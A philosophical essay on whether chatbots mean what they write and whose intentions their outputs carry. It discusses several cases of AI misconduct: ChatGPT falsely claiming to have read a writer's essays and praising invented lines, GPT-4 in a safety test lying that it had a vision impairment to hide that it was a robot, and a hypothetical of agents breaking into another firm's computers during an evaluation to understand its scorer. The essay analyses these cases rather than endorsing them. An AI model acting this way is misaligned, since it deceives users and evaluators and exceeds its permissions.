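Stone and Stojnić think that linguistic rules, not the speaker's intention, determine who a pronoun like "she" refers to. One of their examples comes from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although the sentence would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher. It still sounds wrong if the speaker explains that he meant Thatcher. On their account, the two clauses make parallel statements, so the pronoun refers to whoever is in the same position in the first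 clause, which is Reagan.

That is good evidence that an intention cannot always override the rules. But in other sentences the rules allow more than one reading. "She was wearing her red glasses" may explain how Sita managed to see so far or describe what Maya looked like. Either connection between the two sentences could determine who "she" is, but then something has to determine the connection, and for humans the obvious candidate is what the speaker was trying to say. Stone and Stojnić could answer that speech production selects the connection the same way it selects words. They have less evidence for this than for words, particularly in language models.

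Their practical argument is that we can't criticise what chatbots say unless it means something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It claimed to be reading "every word" and praised lines she had never written. Anyone who calls that claim false is treating it as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that it was false only on the meaning Guinzburg gave it. But she did not choose that meaning, and if she had taken the reply as an admission that ChatGPT had read nothing, she would have misread it. The rules of English determined what the reply meant, just as the rules of chess determine what a chess program's moves are even though the program does not intend to follow them.

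### When the intention would have to exist

The formation view does not settle this dispute. Even if people often have no definite thought until they find the words, their writing may still depend on intentions, so the view gives no reason to stop requiring intentions of a model. The tenant may have worked out that her complaint was about silence only as she typed, but she would still have meant it when she typed it. Someone can therefore agree with Merleau-Ponty about human thought and with Knapp and Michaels about the waves. The prior-thought view does not establish the first premise either, since a text might mean something when nobody had thought anything, even if people always think before they speak.

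Whether timing matters depends on which intention a theory requires.

| What the theory requires | When it has to happen | Is it compatible with the formation view? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone means something by the words | While producing them | Yes |
| A thought with the sentence's content explains the words | Normally before them | Only for thoughts that were already definite |
| The speaker has one kind of bank in mind and not the other | By the time she says "bank" | Yes |
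| The speaker intends to use a name as others do | When she first learns it, perhaps years earlier | Yes |
| The speaker does not intend to use the name in a new way | Whenever she uses it | Yes |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye adopt the second requirement when they explain implicit intentions. It fits Sita, who knew which train to take before she answered, but not a poet who writes that a man's hunger was like a starving rabbit because she needed a rhyme for "grab it". Her search for a rhyme explains the words, and the thought about the rabbit came from them. Yet her line has a literal meaning. If the formation view is correct, much original writing is like this, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account would make it meaningless. They could avoid this by reasonably requiring only that the writer understand and accept the words as she produces them, but they would then give up the idea that the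 intention consists in a thought that explains the words.

They would also lose part of their contrast between Sita and a model. They object that each token a model produces limits what it can say next, so it may answer the same question inconsistently. But Galbraith describes human writers similarly, with each burst of text changing what comes to mind next. The remaining contrast would be that Sita understands what she is saying and cares whether the directions are right.

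None of these requirements seems necessary for "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The words have a long history of use, training on human texts connects the model to that history, and the sentence is true. "Go to the bank early" may need something in the model to favour one sense, but an internal representation could do this without being an intention. It doesn't follow in either case that the chatbot told anyone anything. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether Claude means that Madrid is the capital when it produces the sentence. If it does not, the person who asked has read a true answer, but no one has told him that Madrid is the capital.

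## Whether intentions can be attributed to language models, and to what exactly

Philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, means what a chatbot writes, partly because they disagree about what an intention requires. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had a headache for nine days and that painkillers no longer help, and its reply includes "Please see a doctor this week." He can understand the sentence whether or not anyone meant it. But if his wife asks who told him to see a doctor, the answer is not obvious.

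On the prior-thought view, the model intended the advice only if some earlier state determined what the advice would be. Researchers could look for that state by regenerating the reply many times to see whether the advice recurs, or by replacing the model's activations with those from a message about a headache that began an hour ago to see whether the advice disappears. The experiments on planned words and topics suggest that some models might have such a state, at least for content as general as "see a doctor".

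Passing the test would not be enough to show an intention. Suppose the developers had trained the model to recommend a doctor whenever anyone mentions a symptom. The content would be settled before the first word of the reply, but the sentence would be more like the warning on a packet of pills than advice to this man. To count as an intention, the earlier state also has to be a response to his nine days of headache, and it has to work as an aim, not just as an expectation about which words come next.

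The formation view doesn't require an earlier state with that content, since the advice could have become definite as the model produced it. This seems to make it easier to attribute an intention to the model. But in Merleau-Ponty's version, the words are preceded by a lack felt by someone who has a body and is in a situation that matters to them.

### Merleau-Ponty and machines

Merleau-Ponty's first book illustrates what he meant by a situation with a footballer in the middle of a game. The player sees the pitch as gaps between opponents that call for a run or a pass, rather than as an object with certain measurements. Each move he makes changes what the pitch calls for next.

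The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew on Merleau-Ponty in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) to argue that intelligent behaviour requires a body. He held that even logical thinking grows out of the way our bodies are built and situated. Golden (2025), in *A mesterséges intelligencia nyelvi viselkedése*, a Hungarian paper on the linguistic behaviour of AI, thinks Dreyfus read Merleau-Ponty too narrowly. Dreyfus treated a blind man's stick as a mere instrument, whereas Merleau-Ponty wrote that getting used to a stick, a hat or a car means settling into it, or making it part of one's own body. Golden suggests that if a body can take in new equipment, then new devices, perhaps including AI, may open up new kinds of experience. But the stick extends the body of the man who holds it, so by the same reasoning a chatbot might extend its user's thinking without gaining a body of its own.

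Golden's argument about language is more promising. He uses Saussure's distinction between *langue*, the language as a system, and *parole*, particular acts of speech. Merleau-Ponty distrusted what he called the algorithm, an ideal language with fixed meanings and no history. Golden points out that a language model is different because it is trained on the disorderly things people have actually written. By itself the model remains *langue*, but in a conversation a person supplies a present situation, and the stored meanings become *parole*. On this account, meaning passes from perception into bodily gesture, then into language, the model, and finally the conversation.

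"Please see a doctor this week" is a clear example of spoken speech, since countless people have written it or something close to it. Golden explains why it still means something to the man with the headache. His argument does not give the model an intention, nor does Golden claim it does. He calls the model a machine without intentions, which therefore cannot pretend to be human. He thinks people who call its fluency deceptive are describing their own attitude as listeners. Golden's reading of Merleau-Ponty is more favorable to machines than Dreyfus's, but only on the question of what their words can mean to us.

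Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, would object at an earlier step, because they think many claims about models' linguistic abilities assume that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture. Golden's own reading of Merleau-Ponty supports them. On that reading, no language really exists as an ideal system, and speakers remake it all the time. A model whose parameters no longer change has at most a record of how people wrote up to a certain date, so there is good reason not to say that it contains English. The objection matters less for the advice about the headache, which needs only established words in their established senses.

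People who say that intention requires a body may mean that the speaker must have something at stake. A doctor knows what pain is like and may be worried about the man, but a bored receptionist who has never had a headache can also intend him to see a doctor. Having something at stake may explain why a person struggles to say something new, but people don't seem to need it to intend to pass on routine advice.

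### Answering for the advice

On the act view, the advice was intended if Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to it. If the man types "Why?", the model will probably reply that headaches lasting more than a week sometimes have causes a doctor needs to rule out. That is a good reason, but his wife could have worked it out by reading the conversation. The model's explanation may likewise just fit the text already there, so the answer alone is weak evidence that this reason guided the advice.

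Changing the circumstances gives better evidence of intention, as it does with Anscombe's stalking cat. Suppose the man adds that a neurologist examined him yesterday and found nothing. If the purpose of the advice was to get him examined, the model should now change it, perhaps telling him to go back if he develops new symptoms. If he says that the nearest doctor is 200 miles away, the model should suggest a telephone service instead. A model that kept repeating "Please see a doctor" would not have had that purpose.

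A model that passes this test may still not be committed to what it says. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the ability to track a language's norms and adapt to them, from norm-responsibility, treating what one says as a commitment one can be held to. A model that calls Paris the capital of France will usually accept that Paris is in France, and will adjust when someone corrects it. Leighton thinks this sensitivity makes models genuine participants in language, but also thinks they entirely lack norm-responsibility.

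The difference would show if the man replied that he was sure it was only stress. The chatbot might agree and would face no consequences if he turned out to be seriously ill, whereas a doctor who agreed so easily would have to explain herself.

This is a real difference between the chatbot and the doctor, but it concerns what each can be blamed for. Intending doesn't require norm-responsibility. A cat stalking a bird and a toddler hiding a shoe both act on purpose, although neither can take responsibility for a commitment. Norm-responsibility does seem necessary for promising, and perhaps for asserting something with authority.

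### Whether Grice asks too much

A communicative intention requires more than a purpose. In Grice's terms, whoever gave the advice must have intended the man to see a doctor, and to do so partly because he recognised this intention.

In January 2024 Millière and Buckner gave several reasons to doubt that models have communicative intentions. In people, such intentions are fairly definite, last for some time and fit with the person's other aims and beliefs. They are also nested, as when a lecturer wants to explain one objection to utilitarianism as part of teaching her students about it. By contrast, a model asked to write as a bird scientist gives accurate information about birds, but the same model may declare that birds do not exist if asked to write as a conspiracy theorist.

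Part of this argument is out of date. Millière and Buckner wrote that models lacked the capacity for long-term planning, but developers have since built many systems called agents, which use a model to pursue a goal over many steps. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. They think many of these newer systems arguably qualify. Butlin reserves the word "desire" for systems with a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, but most of these newer systems get their goals from their designers.

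The example of the birds still shows that the network has no single set of aims across all its conversations. But an actor who plays different characters on different nights also says inconsistent things, and we do not conclude that nobody on the stage intends anything. A model's aims might be stable within one conversation even if they differ greatly between conversations.

Millière and Buckner themselves described a possible exception. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

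A lie of this kind has the structure Grice described, because it works only if the hearer recognises that he is supposed to believe it. Millière and Buckner note that the model's goal came entirely from the people who told it to solve the CAPTCHA. This does not rule out an intention to deceive, since an employee who lies for her manager also intends to deceive. A better reason for caution about attributing that intention to the model is that this was one anecdote about a system outsiders could not examine.

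Other philosophers think Grice set the standard too high. According to Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, Attah argues that a model's architecture can support communicative intentions if we understand them functionally, by what they do, and drop Grice's more demanding assumptions. Leighton gives an example that supports dropping those assumptions. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" is communicating, though she hardly intends her father to recognise that she intends him to recognise something. Leighton also mentions small talk and the words of a wedding ceremony, but these are less convincing, because someone who says "How's it going?" usually intends to be friendly, and an official who pronounces a couple married intends to marry them.

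The toddler shows that communication can require only a simple purpose directed at another person. But she does have that purpose, and lowering the standard does not by itself show that models meet it. The claim that an architecture could support a communicative intention also does not establish that a model has one. In the case of the headache, Attah would need a state whose function is to get this man to a doctor by telling him to go. The planned rhymes that researchers have found in models do not have that function.

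Tiehen argues the opposite, keeping Grice's standard and holding that models fail it. He argues that to perform a speech act, a speaker must intend the audience to recognise that very intention, which requires theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe and want. He thinks theory of mind is an understanding of how mental states cause behaviour, and that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. On his view, models therefore perform no speech acts, so the chatbot never advised the man to do anything.

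Tiehen's argument depends on a general claim about what models can learn, and the evidence on theory of mind is mixed. Models have matched people on standard tests, but their performance can drop sharply when researchers make trivial changes to a problem.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave six models messages that ended in identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In some messages the sender had first said he was proud of what he had made, and in others he had asked for blunt criticism. In all six models, a probe of the activations just before the reply could identify whether he wanted recognition or criticism. It was perfectly accurate even on phrasings that were not in its training data, where a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Yet one model gave simple recognition only 65% of the time when the sender wanted it,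 and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. When Kwon pushed that model's activations in a direction related to the sender's wish, the figure rose to 98%.

So these models represent something about what a person wants, and that information can affect the reply. This is a small part of theory of mind, and Tiehen could fairly say that distinguishing pride from a request for criticism falls well short of understanding minds. The intention Kwon found is also the user's, and a model may represent that a man wants praise without having any aim of its own. A more revealing test of whether a model has its own aims would be a case where it represents that the man with the headache wants to hear that it is nothing, but still tells him to see a doctor.

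### Attributing intentions because it works

Interpretationists would accept much less. In their view, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives the best workable explanation of what it does. Lederman and Mahowald use this idea to explain how a model could intend a new name to refer to someone. The idea also fits the headache example. Nobody could predict the assistant's replies by following billions of calculations, but if we suppose that it is trying to get the man examined, we can predict that it will ask about fever, become more urgent if his vision blurs, and drop the subject once he has been examined.

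Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a stronger version, which the 2026 survey also describes. They start from ordinary speech, in which we say that a chatbot answered our question and mean it literally. Answering is something one does for reasons, they argue, so anyone entitled to say that the chatbot answered is also entitled to attribute to it the beliefs and intentions that answering involves.

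The argument depends mostly on its first step, which appeals to how we talk about chatbots, and that step is doubtful. Drivers say that the satnav told them to turn left, but few would conclude that it believed anything about the road. Cappelen and Dever can reply that nobody can ask a satnav what it meant, or argue with it. That is a good reply, but it appeals to how chatbots behave rather than to how we talk about them.

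In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), the philosopher Keith Frankish regards questions about whether language models have intentions as distinctively philosophical. He observes that treating models as systems with beliefs and desires gives us considerable power to predict them. But it is hard to believe that they have desires to communicate and perform speech acts, he thinks, and also hard to believe that they don't.

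Part of the puzzle may be that we expect an intention to lead to further actions and feelings. If the man's sister wanted him to see a doctor, she would ring on Friday to ask whether he had gone. She might offer to drive him, and would be relieved by good news. An ordinary chatbot does none of this once the conversation is over, so attributing an intention to it works well during the conversation but not afterward. Someone could therefore accept that the chatbot has an aim in this conversation while denying that it wants what the sister wants.

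Attributing an intention to a model might be a mistake even within the range of cases the attribution is meant to cover. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models have internal representations, but they worry that models' answers change too much from one prompt to another for them to have stable beliefs. The same worry applies to aims. If an assistant recommended a doctor to a user who wrote "I have had a headache for nine days" but paracetamol to one who wrote "my head has been killing me since last Monday", it would be wrong to say that the assistant was trying to get people with long headaches examined.

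A critic of interpretationism will say that this account only describes behaviour, and that an intention must be something in the system. David Chalmers proposes looking inside the system for "generalised propositional attitudes", which resemble beliefs and desires but need not share every feature of the human kind. A researcher could then ask whether the model contains a goal-like state directed at getting the man examined, without first deciding whether it cares about him.

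The proposal is useful because it gives researchers something to look for, but they do not yet have a reliable way to find it. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein say that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with others, be readable in the same way across subjects, and guide what the model produces. Existing methods do not meet this standard. In Herrmann and Levinstein's tests, probes that had learned to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A test for aims would need similar safeguards. The state that leads the model to send the man with the headache to a doctor should also appear when someone describes a changing mole, and removing that state should change the advice.

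### Whose intention it would be

If there is an intention behind "Please see a doctor this week", something must have it. The network is the most obvious candidate but probably the worst, because the same parameters may serve thousands of conversations at once, and in one of them the model may be playing a quack who tells people to avoid doctors.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes this point with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one writer, but it isn't labeled with which kind. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles and trained a small network to predict them. The articles the network then produced contradicted one another, but individually 31% fitted the first kind of writer, 33% the second, and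 the rest only the third, close to the proportions in the training data.

The network had also learned to represent which kind of author was writing. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

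Andreas concludes that a language model as a whole is not an agent with beliefs or communicative intentions. It can represent the beliefs and intentions of an agent likely to have written the text so far, and these representations then affect what it writes next, much as a person's own intentions would. He discusses an earlier experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and they could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value. Andreas takes the unit to represent part of the reviewer's intention, but it may have represented only tone, since a reviewer can sound cheerful without intending to recommend the product.

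On Andreas's account, the intention would belong to a character, such as the helpful assistant who seems to be talking to the man. The natural objection is that representing someone's intentions is different from having them. A novelist can work out how a murderer would hide a body without intending to hide one. But a novelist's murderer does nothing to the reader, whereas the assistant's advice is addressed to a real man about his headache. If an actor playing a doctor told someone in the audience to have a mole looked at, the advice would be real, and we would credit it to the actor. Andreas's view leaves nobody behind the assistant whom we could credit in the same way.

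According to Andreas, a model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs, and the character takes shape as words are sampled. Suppose the model has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and the next word sampled is "sentient". To continue plausibly, it now has to represent someone who believes that rutabagas are sentient. On the formation view, a thought becomes definite as it is expressed, and here the speaker becomes definite in the same way.

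Andreas was writing about models that had mostly learned to predict text. Post-training largely forms the assistant before the man types anything, and may also give it a general readiness to send people to doctors. But it cannot yet have an aim for this man in particular, because nothing in the training mentioned him.

This makes the single conversation a better candidate than either the network or the character in general, because the nine days of headache and the advice occur together only there. But a conversation is an odd thing to have an aim. If the man starts a new one tomorrow, nothing of the aim remains unless the software has saved some notes. The company might also switch him to a different model halfway through while keeping the text. If the new model then generated a question about whether he had booked an appointment, an interpretationist could say that the aim had survived,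 but anyone who identified the aim with a pattern of activations in the first model would have to say that it was gone and that the second model had formed a similar one.

Leighton points out that a model's outputs may also convey the intentions of its developers, the businesses that deploy it and the users who prompt it. The developers may have intended people with worrying symptoms to hear about doctors, although they have never heard of this man. If a clinic runs the chatbot and has instructed it to refer anyone whose headache has lasted more than a week, then the clinic has advised him, much as it would have with a leaflet. The man intended only to ask a question when he wrote the prompt.

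A chatbot's advice could reflect both its developers' intentions and an aim that belongs to the conversation, just as a receptionist may follow her clinic's policy and also want the caller to be seen. The chatbot's policy is easy to establish because somebody wrote it down or trained the chatbot to follow it. The developers' intentions explain less of the advice when no policy covers the case and the advice depends on details found only in that conversation. The part they don't explain reflects either an aim that belongs to the conversation or no intention at all.

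### Signing what a model wrote

If the tenant had asked a chatbot to write her complaint, read the result and sent it under her own name, she would still have meant it. Grice's conditions are about what someone intends in making an utterance, and she makes the utterance by sending the email. If she sends "nobody has answered the first two" so that the agent will believe it on her word, she meets those conditions, just as someone can mean the printed message in a condolence card. Leighton says a strict follower of Grice would call the model her instrument.

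How much of the email she means depends on how carefully she read it, because she has to understand a statement to mean it. Suppose the draft also says "I have kept a record of every call", and she skims that sentence. The agent is entitled to hold her to it, since she signed the email. But she never intended him to believe it, so she did not mean it in Grice's sense. If she sends the whole email unread, she intends to complain but does not mean any particular sentence in it.

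A reader can also settle an ambiguity that the model left open. In their 2024 paper, Millière and Buckner consider a model that writes of a departing chief executive, "She left the company in a strong position." Either the company or the woman could be in the strong position, and Millière and Buckner doubt that there is any fact about which one the model meant. But if a manager reads the sentence in a draft announcement, takes it to be about the company and sends the announcement out, she means that the company is doing well, even if she never noticed the other reading.

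On the act view, the person who approves a text can say why they kept a sentence but may not be able to say why it is worded as it is. The tenant can say that she kept the sentence about the unanswered emails because it will embarrass the agent. If someone asks why it says "nobody has answered" and not "you have ignored", she may only be able to say that it came that way and she saw nothing wrong with it. She sent those words intentionally without having intentionally chosen them over the alternatives.

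The prior-thought view and the formation view differ about what happens when she reads the draft. She may compare it with a complaint she already had in mind, as the man at the seminar compared sentences with his objection, or the draft may give her a complaint she did not have until then. Whichever view is right, she means the email by the time she presses "send". But the views do matter to whether the model put into words what she had been thinking. The studies of writing assistants suggest that she could sincerely believe it did and be wrong.

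### Reading motives from agents' records

Someone investigating what a group of AI agents did may have to attribute a motive to them before philosophers agree on whether intentions can be attributed to language models. Suppose a company's agents break into another firm's computers during a cybersecurity evaluation. After reading the agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another, investigators conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored the evaluation worked, and were not trying to steal the answer keys.

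An interpretationist could accept this conclusion without deciding what goes on inside an agent. An agent that wants the answers should look for them and lose interest once it has them, while one that wants to understand the scorer should keep asking what the scorer checks, even with the answers in front of it. On this view, saying that the agents wanted to understand the scorer means that this motive makes better sense of what they wrote and did.

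The agents' reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation would be, because an agent writes it before acting and it is meant to influence the next step. But it isn't a direct record of what causes the action. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey cites evidence that the content of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little bearing on whether its final answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical reasoning. An agent might therefore write "find out how the scorer works" and then take an action that this sentence did not cause.

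Messages between agents raise a different difficulty. They can affect the agents that read them, but because a message is written for its readers, what the sender urges them to do may differ from what the sender is trying to achieve. Investigators can be more confident about a motive when private reasoning, messages and actions all point to it than when they have only one of these as evidence.

It is also unclear whose motive explains an attack when many agents take part. Some may have been trying to understand the scorer, while others may only have been following instructions in a message. Similarly, a crowd can break into a building to find one document even though most of its members are only following whoever is in front.

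Rerunning the evaluation would help with both problems. The investigators could give some agents a full description of the scorer in advance and give others the answer keys. If the investigators' conclusion is right, the description should remove most of the reason for an attack, and the answer keys should make much less difference.
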